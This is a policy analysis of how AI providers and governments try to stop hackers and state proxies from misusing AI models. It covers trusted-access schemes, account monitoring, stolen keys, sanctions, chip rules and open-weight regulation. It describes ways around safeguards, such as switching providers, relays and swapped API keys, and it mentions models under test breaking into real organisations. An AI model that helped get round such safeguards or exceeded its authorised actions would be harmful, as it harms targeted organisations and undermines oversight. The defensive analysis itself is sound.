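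The best evidence that such safeguards work concerns Zhipu, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight GLM models. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills by distillation and gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

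Zhipu wanted training data and was not hacking, but hackers can choose among the same models. Strict safeguards on a new model therefore protect less than they seem to while the provider still sells older models with looser safeguards.

Content checks also stop legitimate work. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it acknowledged that it had tuned the safeguards to be cautious and that they would sometimes block harmless requests. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that his routine work on incident response and forensics went to the weaker model. Looser settings would let more attackers through, because an authorised test and a crime can look identical, as seen in the logs from the hacker in Addis Ababa.

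### Trusted access

The providers' answer to this problem is trusted access, which relaxes the safeguards for users they have checked.

The companies started with different access policies. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was opening its tools more widely to people who passed its checks. Google restricted access to its cyber model in July and, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026), published no selection criteria.

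Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now all publish terms for their schemes. Anthropic's are in its *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October 2026. OpenAI's scheme is called Daybreak Trusted Access. Google's terms are in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

| Programme and tier | Who can apply | Main conditions | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Identity or business check; description of the work; login with more than a password | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws |
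| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Proof of testing work; background checks; company-controlled devices | Authorised break-in tests and writing attack code |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems; review together with the US government | Tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
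| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies and governments | Review of identity, trustworthiness and intended use | Fewer refusals on some models, but generally not the newest |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses only | Approval case by case, with a separate one for GPT-6 Cyber | Fewer refusals on the newest models, plus specialised cyber models |
| Google, Fairwind | Governments and trusted Google Cloud customers | Background check; login that resists phishing; internal security teams only | Google's cyber model and CodeMender, an agent that repairs code |

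Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access needs one recognised credential, such as an industry accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without a credential can instead show a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent contract, report or client reference.

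Flynn (2026), Google's vice president for security and privacy, reported in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that the Fairwind programme began in September with more than 650 partners. Google gave priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies whose software many others depend on.

An earlier October version of Anthropic's programme terms comes closest to a test for state proxies. Its reasons for rejecting an organisation include the risk that a government could compel the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A contractor like i-Soon would fail on both grounds, apart from being in China.

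Defense Access looks like the easiest way in for an impostor, because an individual only has to show an identity document and their face and give a plausible account of their work. But the tier does not cover writing attack tools, and Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. A proxy that joined would leave a name and a record of its work with Anthropic, which would defeat the purpose of being deniable. None of the three companies has published how many applicants it refused or how many members it caught misusing their access.

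### Monitoring, bans and sharing

A single request often looks harmless, so providers also look for patterns across an account's activity. This monitoring can catch operations that get past other controls. It caught the Chinese espionage group GTG-1002, but only after the group's attacks had begun. Monitoring works less well when a group spreads its work over several providers, or when a relay sends many customers' requests through one account.

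A ban ends one account's access, but the group behind it may have other accounts, as Alibaba did. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the operators of PROMPTSPY, Android malware that takes instructions from Gemini, could remotely replace the malware's Gemini key if they lost the old one.

Banning an account also doesn't stop software that the user has already finished building. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic believed he was working with the state intelligence service and banned his account, but the system kept running because it used local models.

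Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and act against those accounts together. This should disrupt a relay more than losing accounts one by one, but Anthropic gives no figures for how long groups stay away. Wrongly banned customers can appeal, but only to Anthropic.

Sharing findings helps with users who move to a competitor. In one fraud case, a network of fake dating apps used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for other tasks. Anthropic passed its findings to those companies and gave Apple and Google details that concerned their app stores. Anthropic does not say what any of them did in response. Outsiders can also help, as All Eyes on Wagner did with the operator in Bangui. If companies acted automatically on each other's findings, one mistaken ban could shut an innocent customer out of several services.

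### The clean record of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it had found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, and it partly credited its safeguards. The statement introduces a set of selected case studies, so it may mean only that none of those operations used the two models. A search of all Fable and Mythos use that found nothing would be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic does not describe one.

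Zhipu's retreat supports the idea that safeguards made a difference on Fable, but these safeguards may also have affected the count. Fable 5 passes cyber requests to Opus 4.8, so a hacker who signed up for Fable could have received answers from Opus, and Anthropic might then have recorded this as misuse of Opus. Fable, the stronger model, would still not have helped the hacker, but it would be wrong to conclude that hackers had stayed away from it.

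Fable also had little time to attract misuse, because Fable 5 was on sale for only the last 12 weeks of the nine months the report covers. For example, the hacktivist who attacked European parties was active in the spring, before Fable 5 existed.

The absence of cases proves little, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose three of the half-dozen hacking operations in the report were still running in June, and each would have had a 50 per cent chance of trying Fable without special safeguards. The chance that none of them tried it would still be one in eight (0.5³). If the chance for each was only 20 per cent, because hackers tend to stick with tools that already work, the chance that none tried it would be about a half (0.8³).

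Mythos had far fewer users. Security teams at companies like Apple or Microsoft are unlikely to hack government ministries, so the absence of misuse among such customers shows mainly that Anthropic chose them carefully. Anthropic had begun to extend access by late August, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), but the period covered by the report ended days later.

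Anthropic could also have missed cases. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) relates a Bloomberg report that a few people in a private online chat group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They had used the model since then and still had access when Bloomberg published its report later in April, so Anthropic had either not noticed them or not managed to remove them. They reportedly did not use it for cyberattacks, so the episode doesn't contradict the September statement. David Lindner of Contrast Security told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random chat group could get in, China already had, but he offered no evidence.

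Restricted access probably explains most of Mythos's clean record. Fable's safeguards probably helped, but its short time on sale (12 weeks) and the rerouting of requests could explain much of its result on their own. A report covering the following nine months would be a much better test, because Fable would have been on sale throughout.

### When a verified customer's key is stolen

An identity check establishes who opened an account, but a conventional API key works for anyone who holds it. Someone who steals a key from a customer in a trusted-access programme may get the relaxed safeguards and benefit from the customer's reputation. Stricter checks on customers can therefore make their keys more valuable to steal.

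Anthropic is phasing keys out of its programme. Defense Access currently accepts only keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will accept none. The two higher tiers already require customers to turn keys off. Members are supposed to switch to a system that automatically verifies their software's identity and issues it a short-lived pass. OpenAI has GPT-6 Cyber customers register the internet addresses their requests will come from, so a stolen key should be useless from any other address.

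Key expiry helps most against thieves who use a stolen key for a long time. A seven-day limit would have cut the suspected ShinyHunters affiliate's use of one stolen key from three weeks to one, unless the affiliate could also steal the replacement. Expiry would not stop thieves who can run up a huge bill in a few hours, and a spending cap would work better against them.

Ordinary business customers don't have to meet these conditions. The commercial terms make customers responsible for everything done under their accounts and require them to report a compromise promptly, which they can do only if they notice it. Providers could make short-lived passes the default for everyone. Small developers would find this inconvenient, but they are also the customers least likely to notice a theft.

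Providers have to find the relays that resell access without approval, because rules alone won't stop them. Anthropic forbids resale without its approval, and all three trusted-access programmes forbid members to pass access on. Honest companies follow such rules, but Anthropic found that MiniMax had set up a relay through a shell company with no visible connection to it. Honest buyers can protect themselves by using authorised channels, but buyers who want to hide will avoid them.

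Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude, and Anthropic's controls work there only as well as those companies allow. Amazon's Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety warnings, so Anthropic keeps most Bedrock customers out of its verification programme. Customers of the other clouds must prove that they administer an account before Anthropic links it, and an administrator usually has to switch on the new abilities. These requirements should hinder thieves who switch on AI services their victims never used, but not those with an administrator's login.

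AI vendors that hold keys for several providers are the most attractive targets, as GTG-50020 showed when it took one vendor's whole set. Anthropic limits what such vendors can do with its relaxed safeguards. A security firm may use them for clients if its own staff run the model and check the finished work, which is all the client sees. A firm may also apply to sell a defensive product whose customers cannot direct the model, but Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers write their own requests. OpenAI bars Daybreak members from using it in anything for outside customers and refers them to a separate partner programme.

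These limits reduce the number of places where an outsider can reach a model with relaxed safeguards, but they don't protect the vendor's ordinary keys. Vendors should keep those keys away from systems that process material from strangers, and providers could make that a condition of issuing them.

### Objections and replies

Security researchers complain that controls aimed at criminals hinder legitimate research. Large companies have staff to fill in applications, but independent researchers can't get Anthropic's Red Team Access or OpenAI's Daybreak Red at all, however good their work. During an incident, Hugging Face's staff had to use an open-weight model because commercial models refused to help.

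The companies reply that most defensive work needs no special access. Anthropic says anyone can use its general models to review code, fix known problems and sort through security alerts, and individuals can apply for Defense Access. Flynn says any Google Cloud customer can use CodeMender with publicly available models. These are fair answers for routine work, though Lee's experience suggests that Anthropic treated less work as routine in practice. Two days is also a long wait during a break-in, so a company that may need Defense Access should apply before an emergency.

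Privacy is a second worry. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some users feared Anthropic would store their documents and use them for other purposes. Anthropic says that Persona holds the images, and that Anthropic opens them only when necessary, such as to review an appeal, and does not train models on them. It will still disclose identity data where the law requires. A journalist or dissident may reasonably see a risk in any record that links their passport to their questions, however well Persona guards it. Providers can spare most users that risk by asking for documents only when an account shows warning signs or seeks risky capabilities.

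Access is also unequal between countries. A hospital in Iran faces the same ransomware gangs as a hospital in Ohio, but cannot use Claude to defend itself. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in collaboration with the US government, which gives one state a say in who may use the strongest tools to test another's power grid. Anthropic says it is working with Washington to make more organisations eligible, including abroad. That helps allies more than the Iranian hospital, whose best option is an open-weight model. The companies' strongest reply is that a government hostile to them could take over a hospital's account. This is a reason to limit the riskiest abilities there, but a weaker reason to refuse help with ordinary defence.

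The last objection is that private companies now judge, on partial evidence, who has ties to a state. An organisation they reject cannot appeal to an independent body. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access to its programme at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. American companies that work closely with their government may also be quicker to suspect a Russian contractor than an American one.

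Companies can answer that refusing a customer requires much less proof than accusing a government. A bank turns away customers it has doubts about without proving they did anything wrong, and a rejected applicant to Anthropic's programme can try again after seven days. This argument works for refusals but is weaker when a company publishes an attribution, because readers may take "state-sponsored" as a finding about a government when it began as a decision about an account. Providers could reduce the problem by publishing how many applicants they refuse, by country and reason, and by letting an outside reviewer hear appeals.

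## Controls on weights, computing power and services

AI providers choose most of their own controls, which apply only to their own services. Governments can make such controls compulsory. They can also regulate businesses that providers don't control, such as chip sellers, cloud companies and the developers who publish model weights.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
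| US sanctions | In force | Americans and American companies, and foreigners who involve them |
| US rule on remote use of chips | In force since 19 November 2026; comments open until 19 January 2027 | Anyone who sells, ships or moves advanced chips under US export law |
| US identity checks for cloud customers | Proposed in January 2024, apparently never finalised | US cloud companies and their foreign resellers |
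| US export control on model weights | Repealed in November 2026 | Nobody |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Not law | Nobody yet |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force; the European Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Developers who offer models in the EU |
| China's rules on generative AI | In force since August 2023 | Companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China |

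A measure can be in force and still make no difference to hackers. Three groups are useful test cases: CyberAv3ngers, a front for an Iranian military unit; Aurora, a ransomware gang with no known state tie; and GTG-20006, the suspected Russian intelligence hackers who stole drone technology.

### Sanctions on services

Once the US Treasury lists a person or organisation, American companies may not supply it with money, goods or services without a licence. The ban extends to any company in which listed people own at least 50 per cent. An AI subscription is a service, and a free account very likely is too. Breaking the ban wilfully is a crime, but the Treasury can also fine a company that did not know who its customer was.

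The list includes Russia's GRU and FSB, Iran's IRGC, the Evil Corp gang and Andariel. The Treasury added two members of CARR in July 2024. A provider that serves CyberAv3ngers is serving the IRGC, a listed entity, whatever name is on the account. GTG-20006 would also be covered if it belongs to Russian foreign intelligence. Aurora's members cannot be listed because nobody has publicly named them.

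Recognising a listed customer is harder. A sanctions entry usually gives names, aliases and dates of birth, and sometimes passport numbers, email addresses or cryptocurrency wallets. Providers can compare these with what a customer enters at sign-up, but this identifies only people who give their real details. Finding the others requires combining the provider's records of account activity with the Treasury's information about listed people.

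Resale makes it harder for a provider to know who its customers are. In April 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay about $3 million to settle the Treasury's claims that it had supplied software and services to sanctioned Russian companies and to customers in embargoed places, including Iran and Crimea. It sold much of this through other firms and often did not know who the final customer was. Unlike Microsoft's resellers, which were mostly ordinary businesses, the relays that resell Claude exist partly to hide the customer.

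Sanctions have more effect once someone has linked an account to a listed group. Anthropic learned about the operator in Bangui from outside investigators. The US Treasury has listed Wagner since 2017, so if the operator's organisation counts as part of Wagner, Anthropic had been serving a listed group without knowing, and once it found out, it had a legal duty to stop, in addition to its own terms of service. American providers ban such accounts anyway, so the duty probably matters more to the cloud companies, payment firms and resellers around them, which have less of a reputation to protect.

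Sanctioned groups also change their names. After the 2019 sanctions made victims reluctant to pay Evil Corp, the gang used ransomware under a series of new names. Creating a false customer identity for an AI service is much easier than rebranding ransomware.

Open-weight models mostly fall outside sanctions. The statute behind most US sanctions exempts "information or informational materials", which the Treasury interprets as covering works that already exist but not ones made to order. Published weights arguably qualify and a chatbot's answers arguably don't, though no court seems to have decided this. Hosting a model for a sanctioned group is still a service, but letting the group download a public file probably isn't a breach.

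### Remote use of chips

US export law has long restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but it controls the movement of goods, software and technology, so it did not cover a Chinese company that rented time on chips in a Malaysian data centre. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, a bill meant to close this gap, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

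The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, achieved something similar without a new statute by attaching a condition to the chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone exporting covered chips, re-exporting them or transferring them within a country now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The condition also applies if the use changes after the sale, so a data centre cannot avoid it by buying chips for other customers and later switching to these companies. Data centres that already served such companies have a 90-day period,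 ending on 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The test is where a company has its headquarters, not where it operates. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS had already taken that position on ordinary chip sales in May, when it confirmed that these companies' overseas subsidiaries need licences. The test would miss a hacktivist channel on Telegram, which has no headquarters, and a state unit that rents servers through a shell company headquartered in Cyprus.

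The threshold matters even more, because a group running the largest open models would not reach it by itself. "Significant" means above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H200 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3. Sixty-four H200s total about 1 million units, or 8 per cent of the threshold, and 64 chips twice as powerful would reach only 17 per cent. The group might still be affected if other Chinese or Russian customers had already taken the same data centre over the limit and the owner decided to drop all its Chinese and Russian customers.

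A chip rule could also affect a small group by raising prices, since scarcer chips cost more to rent. In the UK tests, a successful run by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If rents doubled and the whole increase were passed on, the run would cost $84. The smallest ransom GTG-2002 demanded, $75,000, would still pay for nearly 900 runs. The increase would be too small to matter to Aurora or a state unit. It might matter to a volunteer paying out of their own pocket, but they could use a cheaper model, a free trial or somebody else's key.

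### Slowing the laboratories

The rule makes more sense as a limit on the companies that train the models. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from getting round existing chip restrictions through data centres in third countries, and did not mention hackers. Training a leading model takes far more than 760 H200s, so Chinese laboratories that rent chips abroad will quickly reach the threshold.

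If the rule delays the next strong open-weight model, every proxy gets that model later and defenders have longer to prepare. But nobody has shown that the rule will cause much delay, and it does nothing about Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is already on an unknown number of machines.

As a side effect, the rule could also give laboratories that can't get enough chips to serve their own customers an extra reason to publish their weights and let other companies host them. This is a guess about incentives, and Chinese laboratories had other reasons to publish before the rule existed.

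The US has also loosened some controls. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption against selling H200-class chips to China with case-by-case review. The total processing performance of the chips sold there may not exceed half that of the chips the sellers ship to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

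### Identity checks for cloud customers

The January rule introduced limited identity checks. A seller must describe how the Chinese buyer will keep military and other barred users from reaching the chips remotely, and must list the intended remote customers in certain countries, including China and Belarus. The buyer must vet its own users, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). This leaves a Chinese cloud company to decide whether a customer works for Chinese intelligence, and it has little reason to ask a contractor like i-Soon many questions.

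In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a broader rule that would have required American cloud companies and foreign resellers of their services to verify the identity of every foreign customer. The companies would have recorded names, addresses, means of payment, and email and internet addresses, and would have reported foreign customers who trained large AI models capable of helping with cyberattacks. The department could also have barred particular customers or whole countries. The proposal relied on an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2021 and, for the reporting of AI training, on an order by President Biden that Trump revoked in 2025. Commerce appears never to have issued a final rule.

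If it had done so, the checks would have had the same strengths and weaknesses as a provider's own. They would have given investigators a record when a gang rented a server under a real name, and made bulk sign-ups more expensive. An impostor with a stolen American identity would have avoided them by passing as a domestic customer. UNC6508, a China-linked group, would also have avoided them, because it installs open-weight models in its victims' cloud accounts and would not have needed to open one.

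Gangs can also rent from hosting companies outside the United States, some of which advertise that they ignore complaints. Unlike identity checks, sanctions can force American network and payment companies to stop dealing with these hosts. The Treasury has sanctioned several of them since early 2025.

### US rules on releasing weights

No US federal law stops a developer from publishing model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, added a category for weights to the export rules and would have required licences to export those of the most advanced closed models. It exempted published weights. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 chip rule formally removed the category, according to Morrison Foerster. The government has mainly lost a legal tool for stopping the transfer of a closed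 model's weights to a foreign buyer.

Executive Order 14409 set up a classified government assessment of frontier models before release under a voluntary approach, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). In practice, the testing seems to be less optional. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a bill that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". It also reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Carvao, in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, thinks the policy looks like "a course correction made under pressure". A later administration could drop requirements that this one imposes through pressure.

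California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws mostly impose duties to document and publish information.

Three bills in Congress go further. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

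| Bill | Stage | Who would test models | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised version, sponsored by Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Government could block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Announced by Sen. Adam Schiff on 3 December | Independent verification organisations | Developers would need approval before release |
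| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, with an outline published on 19 November | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models would have to meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block release |

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, calls the SAFE AI Act "forthcoming". All three proposals are also short of time, because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro three months after K3, so several more generations of open models could be released before then.

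Whether such a law covers open models depends largely on how it defines release. An earlier Senate bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), covered them by defining "deploy" to include publishing an open-source system. Neither the comparison by Hashim and colleagues nor the SAFE AI Act announcement distinguishes open models from closed ones. If a bill required testing before deployment, an American open-weight developer would have to pass the test before publishing, which is the only time the test could be useful.

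*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the July version of the FRONTIER Act, explains that any developer who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to produce transparency and incident reports. Only developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and undergo yearly audits. The strictest tier would cover about five companies.

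One provision of the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This seems to fit the July 2026 incidents, in which models under test broke into real organisations. It probably wouldn't cover attacks that hackers direct, such as when Aurora's operator told an agent to attack a company, because the agent did what its user intended.

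The main limit on all three bills is jurisdiction. The strongest open-weight models come from China, and the Commerce Secretary can't order Moonshot, in Beijing, not to publish its models. Washington could forbid American sites to host a Chinese model and American companies to use it. But CyberAv3ngers, GTG-20006 and (as far as anyone knows) Aurora all operate outside the United States and could download the model elsewhere, so the ban would mainly restrict other users.

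### EU and Chinese rules

The EU's AI Act, which is already law, treats open models somewhat more leniently than closed ones. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model under a free licence, including its weights and architecture, doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

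The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking it, reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Offering weights for download in the EU counts as putting the model on the market, so these duties apply to foreign developers too. Kimi K3 and its successor very likely exceed the threshold.

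Since August the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company can withdraw a closed model in an afternoon, but recalling published weights would remove only the official download page and perhaps some European mirrors, and existing copies would still work. The Commission's strongest power is therefore least effective against the models that hackers can run unsupervised, and its main influence is over what developers do before publishing.

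China's government can stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing its models, which Washington and Brussels cannot do. So far it has mostly encouraged publication, and its global action plan of July 2025 called for more open-source cooperation. Its 2023 rules require companies to pass a security assessment before offering certain chatbots to the Chinese public, but exempt developers who don't offer a service there. Separate rules require AI services that generate realistic text, images or voices to check users' real identities. These checks let the Chinese authorities identify a Chinese chatbot's users, but they don't help foreign victims or hinder a unit that works for those authorities.

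Beijing has a reason to care about the misuse of open models, because criminals can use them against Chinese companies as easily as against foreign ones. A safety framework that a Chinese standards committee issued in September 2025 lists such misuse among the risks. Moonshot removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training, which suggests that a Chinese developer can recognize the problem without an American order, though the removal evidently didn't solve it.

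### Before publication and after

UK AISI sorts methods for managing the risks of open-weight models into training, safeguarding, auditing and access. It says that no single method guarantees safety but that combining several could reduce the risk.

The best evidence for the training route concerns biology. In 2025 the institute and the research group EleutherAI trained a set of small models on data from which they had removed text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training meant to teach them the missing knowledge, and their performance on unrelated subjects did not suffer. Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information supplied in a request.

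This approach is less suited to hacking, as K3.1 Pro suggests, because hacking skill, unlike dangerous biology, is not a fairly separate body of facts. An attacker can also give a model the manual for the target system, and the biology models could still use information supplied this way.

Staged release means offering a model through a service before publishing its weights. Moonshot already does this. It published Kimi K3's weights four days after the American and British testers reported that the model's safeguards had stopped nothing. Such voluntary testing gives defenders a warning, but someone in Beijing would have to act on the results to change the release.

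Access rules could apply to the sites that distribute weights and to the companies that run models for customers. A download site could check who is asking, but a single dishonest applicant can leak the weights. Meta made the first serious attempt at such checks in February 2023, when it offered its LLaMA model only to researchers it approved, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download. Sites could more usefully remove copies that other people have modified so that they no longer refuse requests, though this would inconvenience only casual users.

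Companies that run open models for customers are a better target for regulation because they handle every request. Requiring them to log use, look for signs of hacking and share findings would restore some of the monitoring that a closed model's provider can do. CyberAv3ngers' gateway suggests that the group relies at least partly on models hosted by other companies, so the requirement might affect it. However, GTG-20006 could avoid the requirement by moving to its own hardware, and a gang could look for a host in a country without one.

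### The case against restricting open models

In July 2026, after Kimi K3 appeared, the Trump administration considered banning or limiting open-weight models. Most of the AI industry supported an open letter that Nvidia organised against the idea. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but did so a few days later. Anthropic did not sign, but said it did not want a ban. Mike Masnick accused Anthropic in Techdirt of wanting to prohibit everything that makes open models good.

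Masnick argues mainly on grounds of competition that open models let companies build products without depending on a few American providers, and that restricting them would hurt far more people than it protected. Companies on both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open model and Anthropic has never released one. A high threshold does leave almost every open model alone, as critics of Masnick's view usually reply, but the few models above it are also the only ones good enough to compete with Claude or ChatGPT, so the argument about competition still partly holds.

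Restrictions would also hinder research that needs access to weights, including some of UK AISI's. A government could let approved researchers study restricted weights on secure machines, though this would suit a national institute far better than a doctoral student in Nairobi.

The objection most relevant to proxies is that restrictions push people towards less accountable suppliers. If American and European developers cannot publish strong models, defenders who need to run one on their own machines will use Chinese models, as Hugging Face already did during its break-in. Hackers who now rent an open model from a well-known cloud company, which keeps records and answers court orders, may move to a host that does neither.

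Blocking a model's release achieves little if an equivalent is already available for download, because users will switch to it. But if the model would be the first open one with a dangerous ability, there is no substitute yet, and delaying its release protects people, mostly from volunteers and small gangs. This is a reason to judge each release against what is already public, which took the two institutes only days for K3.

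Moonshot used a looser standard in its promise about K3.1 Pro, because the "absolute frontier" includes closed models. A rule that compared K3.1 Pro only with other open models would have stopped it, or at least held it back.
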